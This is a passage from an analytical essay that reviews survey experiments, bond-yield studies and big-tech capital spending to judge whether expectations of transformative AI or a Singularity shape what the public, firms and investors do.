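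The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each, some people read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

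The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. A result is usually called significant if its P value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P values correct for this.

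| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
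| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about 7% of the scale's length. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment had no British participants, though, so it wasn't an exact repeat.

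This is good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make ordinary readers care less about bias or job losses. It is weak evidence about officials, editors or funders, the people critics mostly have in mind. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million must choose how much to spend on each. To test whether extinction stories draw resources away from present harms, researchers would have to track grants or the time committees spend on hearings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

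### Messages that might make people act

Campaigners want to know which warnings lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

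This method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, which ordinary ratings don't. But it yields only relative scores. If a message's score is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share they picked it as worst, the average over all messages must be zero, however persuasive they are. The scores therefore can't show whether any message, even the top or bottom one, would lead people to protest. The test also didn't measure whether people who read only about extinction would then write to a politician.

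Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want public pressure for AI regulation, and they hope that safety testing and audits introduced to protect jobs or children will also guard against catastrophe. They take extinction seriously and had no obvious wish to see the extinction message fail, but its failure supports the strategy they recommend. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and a single one, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme.

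Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the result, including that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. If the second explanation is right, a scenario like *AI 2027* seems absurd to readers who expect growth to be linear. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in late 2024. Some read a fictitious political statement about the economic effects of automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0,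 while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects are larger than those of the dates in Menon and Zhang's study, possibly because the statements included promises, such as protecting workers, as well as a prediction. The extra demand for intervention was vague, though. Each of the three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation and redistribution.

Participants could also choose a petition and follow a link to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did, roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. This is the best available measure of how much survey answers overstate action. None of the statements made people more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them about three points less willing. Only about 340 people signed, too few to reliably detect a modest effect of any statement on actual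 signatures.

### Managers and firms

Managers and firms respond more strongly than the public, at least when the information concerns their own business. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research on productivity gains from AI, one summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, and a neutral one described the main AI companies.

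The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI. The displacement video lowered managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of those who watched it scored below the neutral group's average. It also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations. The prediction of displacement could therefore be partly self-defeating, because it discouraged the adoption that would displace workers, and partly self-fulfilling, because it discouraged hiring. The experiment measured only intentions, minutes after the video.

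Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed firms for longer. He told randomly chosen German firms about measured productivity gains from AI and how many firms in their industry used it. Their beliefs about AI's potential rose. A year later, adoption was more likely in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This is the clearest experimental case of a belief about AI changing behaviour, though the change depended on the respondent's authority to act.

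Two further experiments come close to testing the racing argument, in which companies invest because they think their rivals will. *Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. On average, the firms had underestimated the share of similar domestic firms investing in AI by 14 percentage points. Half of them then learned the true figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms planned to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.33% among the rest, an increase of more than a fifth.

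Beliefs about domestic rivals accounted for the change. Each percentage-point increase in the share of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points, while beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect. The domestic effect was stronger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that firms feared falling behind. But a firm may also take its rivals' spending as a sign that AI is worth buying, and Baumann and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations.

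The finding is not entirely consistent across studies. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms. Learning how many competitors used advanced technology raised firms' plans to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on their plans for AI, though Cullen and colleagues say they can't rule out a modest one.

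These firms were mostly ordinary businesses. They were deciding whether to buy tools that already exist, not whether to build superintelligence, and the information they received was about the present. An experiment more relevant to the Singularity would tell the heads of AI laboratories that a rival expected to automate its research within a year, but there are too few such people for anyone to learn much from it.

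### Officials, investors and China

No published experiments seem to have told legislators or investors that AGI was near and recorded what they did. Such experiments are possible, though. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, used the polling firm YouGov to recruit 117 British MPs in October 2024. Comparing two separate groups of about 58 MPs would have reliably detected only differences of at least about 26 percentage points, so each MP judged several scenarios instead. This design gives more precise results, but it also lets the MPs guess what the researchers are comparing. Some officials have read scenarios about AGI, but they were not randomly assigned to read them, so we can't tell from their later decisions what effect the reading had.

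Evidence on the "race" with China is thin too. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, another chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report, describes an experiment in which Americans read messages about competition with China and then answered questions about military AI and cooperation. Most of the messages had little effect, but agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27% among those who read a warning about the risks of an arms race. The experiment ran in 2018, when such messages competed with far less news about Chinese AI.

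A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, points the other way. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after people considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. But the pollsters asked the same people the same question twice, with a leading prompt in between and no control group, so some may have given the answer the prompt invited. After the prompt, half still preferred limits on AI development.

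### Small average effects and committed groups

These weak effects on the public are compatible with the account in which the expectation works through small, committed groups. A survey experiment measures averages, which can hide a few people whose lives change. Jaan Tallinn became a major donor after reading Yudkowsky online. If one reader in 1,000 reacted as strongly, that would be about two of the roughly 1,830 people who read one of Menon and Zhang's forecasts. If both moved from the bottom of a five-point scale to the top, the average would rise by 0.004 points. No survey of that size could detect this, so the experiment can neither confirm nor rule out that such people exist.

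The people who do respond strongly may be unusual. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that members of the AI safety community are better than most people at facing messages about death. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered questions before and after a Harvard event on AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. They had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so these increases may partly reflect a wish to agree with the speakers. The high initial estimate is more informative than the increases, because it shows how much such an audience differs from the public.

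The same results would appear if forecasts of AGI had little effect on anybody, and companies were spending for profit and citing the forecasts only for show. Forecasts might also work slowly, through years of repetition that one reading can't reproduce. The experiments therefore count mainly against the idea that a frightening date quickly persuades the public, who then demand action from governments.

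A lottery could test the committed-group account more directly. Some fellowships that prepare people for careers in AI safety or policy have more qualified applicants than places. If one of them chose among those applicants at random and followed everyone for five years, it could compare the jobs taken and money raised by those it admitted and those it turned away. The study would not measure effects on people who never apply, but those people matter little if the account is right.

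## Bond prices: whether investors expect transformative AI

Economists have looked to the bond market for evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that causes large, lasting changes to living standards, growth or human survival. They look there because, unlike survey respondents, people who lend money to the US government for thirty years can lose a great deal by misjudging the future.

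A government bond is a loan with fixed repayments. Investors trade bonds after the government issues them, and a bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price. When the price rises, the yield falls, because the buyer pays more for the same repayments. The real yield is the return after inflation. The US Treasury sells some bonds, called TIPS, whose repayments rise with consumer prices, so their yields directly measure the real interest rate.

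### Why bonds and not technology shares

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give four reasons to distrust AI companies' share prices as a measure of whether investors expect transformative AI. Shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone, so a high share price can reflect hope about AI but not fear of extinction. The company that builds transformative AI may not keep the profits, for instance because a government takes it over. It may not be listed on a stock exchange, or may not exist yet. And faster growth can push share prices down, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits.

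A Treasury bond pays the same amount whichever AI company succeeds. If its price changes while investors' confidence in repayment stays the same, they must have changed how much they value money paid in the future. They would value it less if they expected AI to bring either abundance or extinction.

### The interest rate in a transformed economy

Standard theory gives the long-term real interest rate as a sum:

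r = ρ + q + γ·g − ½·γ²·v

Here r is the real rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer having things now), and q is the yearly risk of extinction. Consumption growth has expected value g and variance v, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to persuade them. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save either. Uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people who might end up poor save more as insurance.

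Suppose impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1, and growth is certain, so the last term is zero.

| Scenario | Impatience | Yearly extinction risk | Growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Abundance | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Doom | 1% | 8% | 2% | 11% |

When expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, the real rate rises from 3% to 11%, or from 5% to 21% if γ is 2. The rise from 3% to 11% cuts the price of a bond that pays $1,000 in thirty years from $412 to about $44. The doom scenario, in which the chance of extinction within a decade is 57%, also gives a rate of 11%, so we can't infer from the rate whether investors expect doom or abundance.

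Shares are hard to interpret because the effect of abundance on their price depends on γ. In the simplest model, a share is worth its next dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate of dividends. With the same numbers and γ at 1, that gap is 1 point in both the ordinary and the abundant scenario, so a share paying $10 is worth $1,000 in each. With γ at 2, the gap is 3 points in the ordinary scenario and 11 in the abundant one, and the share falls from $333 to $91.

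Bond yields rise much less if investors think abundance is possible than if they are nearly certain of it. If they see a 20% chance of 10% growth for thirty years and an 80% chance of 2%, the thirty-year rate is about 3.7%, and even a 50% chance of 10% growth raises it only to about 5%. A dollar is worth far more to people in the ordinary future than in the abundant one, so the bond's price depends mostly on the ordinary future. A modest probability of abundance should therefore be much harder to detect in bond prices than near-certainty.

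### Low rates as evidence against a near date

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 essay that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. The US thirty-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. They put existing forecasts into a version of the formula that allows for uncertainty, assuming an 85% chance that transformative AI raises growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance that it ends humanity.

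| Chance of transformative AI | Resulting rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gave a rate of 2.8%, already higher than the actual rate. Since real rates in their data had never passed 5%, Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and didn't seem to consider it very likely in the following decades. They said investors were either right or making a mistake worth at least $1 trillion to anyone who bet against them.

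The argument depends on real interest rates following growth expectations. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues compared countries' real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. In countries where they could use inflation-linked bonds, a growth forecast one percentage point higher was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger group of countries, where they had to subtract forecast inflation from ordinary yields, the figure was only 0.2, and growth forecasts explained about 1% of the variation in real rates. At 0.6, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about five points to real rates, instead of the eight that a one-for-one relationship would give, but this extrapolates far beyond the growth rich countries have experienced.

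Real rates have risen a good deal since the essay. *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, notes that the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds on 19 November 2026 at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview from that March, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%. That is 1.15 points above its level at the end of 2022. The 2023 model would produce a rise of about that size if investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance by 2043.

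However, there are at least three other explanations for the rise. One is that investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, to which *US-Anleihen* (2026) attributes a jump in ten-year real yields from 2.66% to 2.91% over four trading days in November 2026. Another is government debt. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, notes that long yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, and concludes that deficits are driving yields. The third is borrowing by AI companies, which Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, cites alongside government borrowing. Some evidence supports this explanation. The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) describes a week in which the Nasdaq 100 fell 5.5% and ten-year yields fell 0.17 percentage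 points.

If companies' borrowing is the cause, AI is raising interest rates because companies are competing for savings, not because bondholders expect abundance. That competition would push rates up even if every lender thought the data centres were a mistake. Halperin accepts that this is probably happening. He still thinks that rates are far below what they would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI, and that investors don't foresee explosive growth in the next five or ten years, perhaps even twenty. I think the argument holds for the extreme cases. The 2023 model implies double-digit rates if investors saw an even chance of transformative AI within five years, and no plausible mixture of deficits and central-bank policy would hide an effect that large. The argument is much weaker as evidence that investors don't see a 20% chance over twenty years.

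### Whether anyone could profit from the bet

The main reply to Chow and colleagues is that nobody can profit from correctly predicting transformative AI. Imagine a contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Its owner will then be dead or so rich that $100 means nothing, so nobody would buy it on the last day. Nobody would buy it a day earlier either, knowing that they couldn't resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every day back to the present. A bet that interest rates will rise is a little better, because they could rise before transformative AI arrives. But the bettor benefits only if enough other people come to expect transformative AI while there is still time to spend the winnings.

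One commenter on the essay made the simpler objection that prices combine traders' beliefs, and that traders have no probability of transformative AI in mind.

Chow and colleagues answered that the first objection "proves too much". Anyone who bets against a wrong price needs other investors to agree eventually, so the objection would rule out every such bet, including the many that traders make. They also argued that investors had already considered the idea. Masayoshi Son had raised about $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund while predicting superintelligence by 2047, and the fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years. Chow and colleagues conceded only that someone who thinks markets learn very slowly, and also expects AI to take over more or less overnight, has good reason not to bet.

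The two sides differ mainly on how long the warning will be. An ordinary trader who is right early can enjoy the profit whenever other investors catch on. A trader who bets on transformative AI can use the profit only between the time others catch on and the time money stops mattering. The reply therefore succeeds if AI transforms the economy in a few weeks, but fails if the change takes a decade, which leaves plenty of time to use the profit.

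Believers can still borrow now and spend, which doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year should be willing to borrow $10 today at any interest rate below 100%, because they expect to repay only half the time. But banks lend individuals limited amounts, and a few thousand people living beyond their means would not move world interest rates. Rates would move only if millions of households or large institutions saved less. Low rates are therefore better evidence about savers in general than about the best-informed investors, who may have decided that betting on bonds was the wrong way to use what they knew.

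### Yields around model releases

Interest rates have too many causes for their level to show whether investors expect transformative AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi therefore studied how rates changed around dates when investors learned something about AI. The version of 8 July 2026 uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these laboratories because their models appeared most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard.

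In simple theory, if investors thought AI would speed up growth or threaten human survival, bond yields should rise when a new model is released. Instead, Treasury yields at some maturities fell on average by more than 0.1 percentage points from their level thirty trading days before a release, and they stayed lower for about six weeks after it. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond with a single payment thirty years away by about 3%. Most of the decline came in the ten to fifteen trading days before the release, possibly because outside experts often get early access to models.

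Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus. They called a release good news for progress if the median forecast for the first general AI system moved earlier around that release, and bad news if the forecast moved later. Yields fell markedly around the 17 good releases and by small, statistically insignificant amounts around the 13 bad ones.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and the period also included a banking crisis and rapid changes in official interest rates, so the result could be a coincidence. Two tests checked for this. The first, a permutation test, replaced the real dates with random ones 5,000 times, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and counted how often the random dates gave as large a change. This assumes that laboratories' release days are effectively random. The second kept the real dates but shifted the bond data backwards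 or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for one laboratory's release hastening another's, but it needs later bond data, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

The table gives the P values, adjusted for testing many bonds at once. The window is the number of trading days on each side of a release.

| Releases | Window | Random dates | Shifted bond data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 days | 0.039 | 0.080 |
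| All 30 | 30 days | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 good | 15 days | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 good | 30 days | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad | 15 days | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 bad | 30 days | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is strongest for good news over the shorter window. The evidence that the effect lasts six weeks is weaker, because three of the four results for all releases or good releases over the longer window are not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

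Further checks mostly support the result. Laboratories might release models near other events that move bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi also drew their random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation or employment reports, Treasury auctions or big technology conferences. The fall in yields around good releases remained significant for long bonds. It also held after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but removing any single date changes the result little. Removing two or three can make it insignificant, though yields still fall.

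I would put more weight on the overlap between releases. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and a window of thirty trading days on each side covers about three months, so many days belong to several releases at once. The statistical method handles this by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up, but GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 probably did not surprise investors equally.

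### How large a change of mind

To infer investors' beliefs from yields, Andrews and Farboodi used a model close to the formula above, with γ set at 2. They first tried to rule out uncertainty as the cause of the change in yields. Uncertainty about a permanent change in growth builds up over time, so it should lower rates more for more distant years. A change in expected growth or extinction risk would shift rates for all distant years by about the same amount. They found an even shift, which suggests that uncertainty played little part.

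The average release then matches a fall of either 0.049 points in expected yearly growth or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an abundance that makes savings stop mattering. The second number is twice the first because γ is 2. Across 30 releases, the totals are 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The growth total is large enough that investors who started out expecting 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%. Andrews and Farboodi call the sizes surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

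Comparing ordinary Treasuries with inflation-protected ones tests whether extreme outcomes could fully explain the price changes. Extinction would make both worthless, so if only its probability had changed, their prices would have moved by the same proportion. At long maturities they didn't, so investors must also have changed their expectations about futures in which bonds still pay. Ordinary bonds rose more in price, which suggests that investors came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

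Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation of the result. Their study first appeared in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. The abstract of the autumn version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), said that the falls in yields corresponded to lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* describes the main sample at the time as 15 releases from five laboratories in 2023 and 2024, and quotes Farboodi suggesting that investors might fear lost jobs and rising inequality. (It also mistakenly says that bond prices fell, when they rose.) The 2026 abstract concludes instead that investors "may take seriously the possibility of transformative impacts from AI".

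The newer sample is twice as large, but yields fell in both. The main change is that, between the two versions, other economists proposed ways yields could fall even when investors expect AI to speed up growth. Readers of the earlier version could conclude that investors did not expect the Singularity, but its data never showed that.

### Explanations for the wrong sign

The simple formula treats everyone as one average saver. If AI makes some people richer and others poorer, the interest rate may depend on those who become poorer. Suppose the economy grows at 10%, nearly all the gains go to shareholders, and the people who hold safe bonds expect their own consumption to shrink by 2% a year as wages fall. With impatience of 1% and γ of 1, the formula gives a rate of −1% for these bondholders. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, builds a model of this kind in a 2026 paper.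 According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls close to zero.

In 2023 Chow and colleagues argued that inequality would only dampen the rise in rates, because rich investors count for most in the market and growth of 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone. This is reasonable for 30% growth, but less so for 5% or 10%. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that people's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour they will control, and found that interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Two models by the same economist thus give opposite answers, so a change in yields is hard to interpret without an assumption about who will gain.

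Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, proposes that the gains go mainly to wealthy households, who save a large share of any extra money. Their savings flow into bonds and push yields down. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer. Lower rates would support high share prices and more investment in AI.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that investors accept a lower yield on US debt because they expect AI to speed up growth, which would raise tax revenue and make the debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around good AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it mostly followed its usual path. This is evidence against the explanation, though they looked only at five-year insurance, and news about AI may affect the government's finances over a much longer period.

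Investors may also fear a disaster that leaves survivors. Extinction would make a bond worthless, but a guaranteed payment is especially valuable after a severe slump or a war, so fear of a survivable disaster raises bond prices and lowers interest rates. "Doom" is too broad a word here because it covers both fears, which push interest rates in opposite directions.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't bad. The probability that Metaculus forecasters gave to human-level AI existing before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the good ones. But that probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so almost all of this evidence comes from the first year.

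### Open-weight models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports the result that is hardest for any of these accounts to explain. It adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, such as Meta's Llama and several Chinese systems, for a sample of 23 open and 24 closed models. Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by roughly 0.1 points around open releases. Pooling the two groups gave an effect close to zero.

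Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both. If investors were mainly changing their estimates of when AGI will arrive, yields should have moved in the same direction each time. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will gain. Closed models could concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones could spread them more widely or lead many firms to borrow for their own systems. Under the inequality explanation, these differences would produce roughly the observed pattern. He also acknowledges that other events may have coincided with these dates, and in some of his tests the rise around open models is hard to distinguish from the general trend.

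His results conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's in another way. He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, and their strongest evidence depends on that division. The samples and methods differ, so this doesn't refute them. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical support was weaker. Their main sample included DeepSeek in 2025 but no longer does. They justify dropping it by its place on the leaderboard, which is reasonable, but the main result now describes only closed models.

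### Technology, expectation and the cost of borrowing

Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that investors respond to AI news when they price assets unrelated to AI companies. They don't show that investors expect a Singularity. Ordinary productivity gains, lower inflation and the concentration of wealth among a few shareholders could each move bond prices in the observed direction.

These studies also can't separate the expectation from the technology, because a new model changes both on the same day. An essay published without a new system is a better test. In February 2026 the investment-research firm Citrini published one, written as a memo from June 2028, that described AI destroying white-collar jobs and consumer spending. It spread widely and share prices dropped. In the Mercatus Center interview Halperin takes this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though his host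 says only that the market "allegedly" responded. A single fall after one essay could easily be a coincidence, but many such cases, with dates and a comparison group, would be better evidence of the effect of a story than 30 product launches.

Bond yields can't show whether expectations cause investment either, but they do set part of its cost. Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued to build data centres. If a model release lowered the rate on a loan of that size by 0.1 percentage points, the company would save $27 million a year, far too little to affect the decision to build. If investors became fully convinced that the Singularity was coming, the effect would be much larger, and in the simple theory it would discourage building by raising interest rates. A data centre that earns 8% a year after inflation is worth building if borrowing costs 3%, but not if it costs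 11%. Unless the same news raised the expected return by as much, a widely shared belief in coming abundance would make that abundance more expensive to bring about.

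## Company spending, contracts and filings

Five American companies pay for most of the data centres that advanced AI needs. Their combined capital spending, on buildings and long-lasting equipment, was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023 and rose to $381 billion in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the figures below, in billions of dollars, from company accounts and forecasts.

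| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The 2026 figures date from the first half of that year and come mostly from the companies. The 2027 figures are the Wachters' estimates, since no company had published a forecast. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The 2026 total equals about 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s.

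Most of the companies give commercial reasons for the increase. Amazon has promised computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet has contracts to supply its own AI chips, and Oracle points to rising revenue. Meta, by contrast, has said it intends to keep increasing investment alongside its Superintelligence Labs initiative, according to Wachter and Wachter. Its data centres mainly serve its own products, so it can't point to cloud customers as the others can. But it earns its money from advertising, which AI also improves, and it doesn't say how much of the $135 billion is for superintelligence.

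### The risk of building too little

Executives often defend this spending by arguing that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, because Google could use any spare data centres for its other services. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar comparison on a podcast in September 2025, but based it on the possible arrival of superintelligence. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher, since a company that planned for superintelligence in five years would be badly placed if it came in three.

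To put numbers on Zuckerberg's argument, suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if it builds quickly and superintelligence doesn't come soon. If it builds slowly and superintelligence does come soon, it loses $2,000 billion, roughly what the whole company was worth at the time. If p is the chance that superintelligence comes soon, the expected loss is $2,000p billion for building slowly and $200(1 − p) billion for building quickly. The two are equal when p is about 9%. At 20%, the expected loss is $400 billion for building slowly and $160 billion for building quickly. At 5%, the figures are $100 billion and $190 billion, so Meta should build slowly.

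On these numbers, an executive who sees a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving soon should still build quickly, so the spending doesn't show that Zuckerberg expects it. If Meta could reuse most of the equipment and waste only $50 billion, a 2.4% chance would be enough to justify building quickly. If building quickly would prevent only half of the $2,000 billion loss, because a rival might win anyway, the chance would have to be about 17%.

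The calculation's weak point is the $2,000 billion figure, which nobody can check. Raising it to $20,000 billion lowers the necessary chance to 1%, so a large enough guess about the stakes can justify almost any budget. The same calculation would also apply to an ordinary product, without superintelligence, that threatened to take Meta's users.

### Working back from spending to belief

Several studies have tried to infer what managers believe from what they spend. An early one, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), argued that Alphabet's managers could have spent much more on AI, and that their restraint suggested they did not expect transformative AGI by 2043. It applied similar reasoning to Anthropic, then worth about $4 billion. If AGI were worth $100 trillion a year, a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of that for ten years would be worth $10 trillion.

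Alphabet spent $32 billion in 2023 and forecast $180 billion for 2026, so the same reasoning would now suggest that its managers expect AGI. They may have changed their minds, but AI products also began to sell during those three years, which would have raised spending whatever they thought about AGI.

The Wachters make the most careful attempt. They assume that companies don't knowingly build data centres that lose money, and ask how much more productive the AI sector must have become to justify the spending. AI equipment lasts about four years, so companies must replace a quarter of it annually. Spending of $155 billion in 2022 would therefore maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies will spend $2,452 billion, if the estimates hold. In the model, companies whose productivity rises by a factor m want m times as much equipment. They replace what wears out in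 the first year, buy the extra equipment, and then maintain the larger stock for three years:

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)

The solution is m ≈ 2.7. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, m would still be about 2.4, so the result doesn't depend much on the 2027 column, the least certain in the table.

A single jump of this size adds only about 5% to US output by 2030 because the AI sector starts out small. To allow for further progress, the Wachters assume a 50% chance of another equal jump in 2029 and again in 2030.

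| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The Wachters derive only the size of each jump from investment data, although they write that they derive the singularity itself that way instead of assuming it. They chose the 50% chance because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they cite published forecasts that disagree widely. The one-in-four chance of a "singularity" therefore does not come from company spending. The word also has a milder meaning here than it did for Good or Vinge. An economy 58% larger by 2030 would be astonishing, but the model includes no machines that improve themselves and no point beyond which humans can't foresee events. By the Wachters' calculation, Amodei's forecast of a "country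 of geniuses in a datacenter" would require roughly one more jump.
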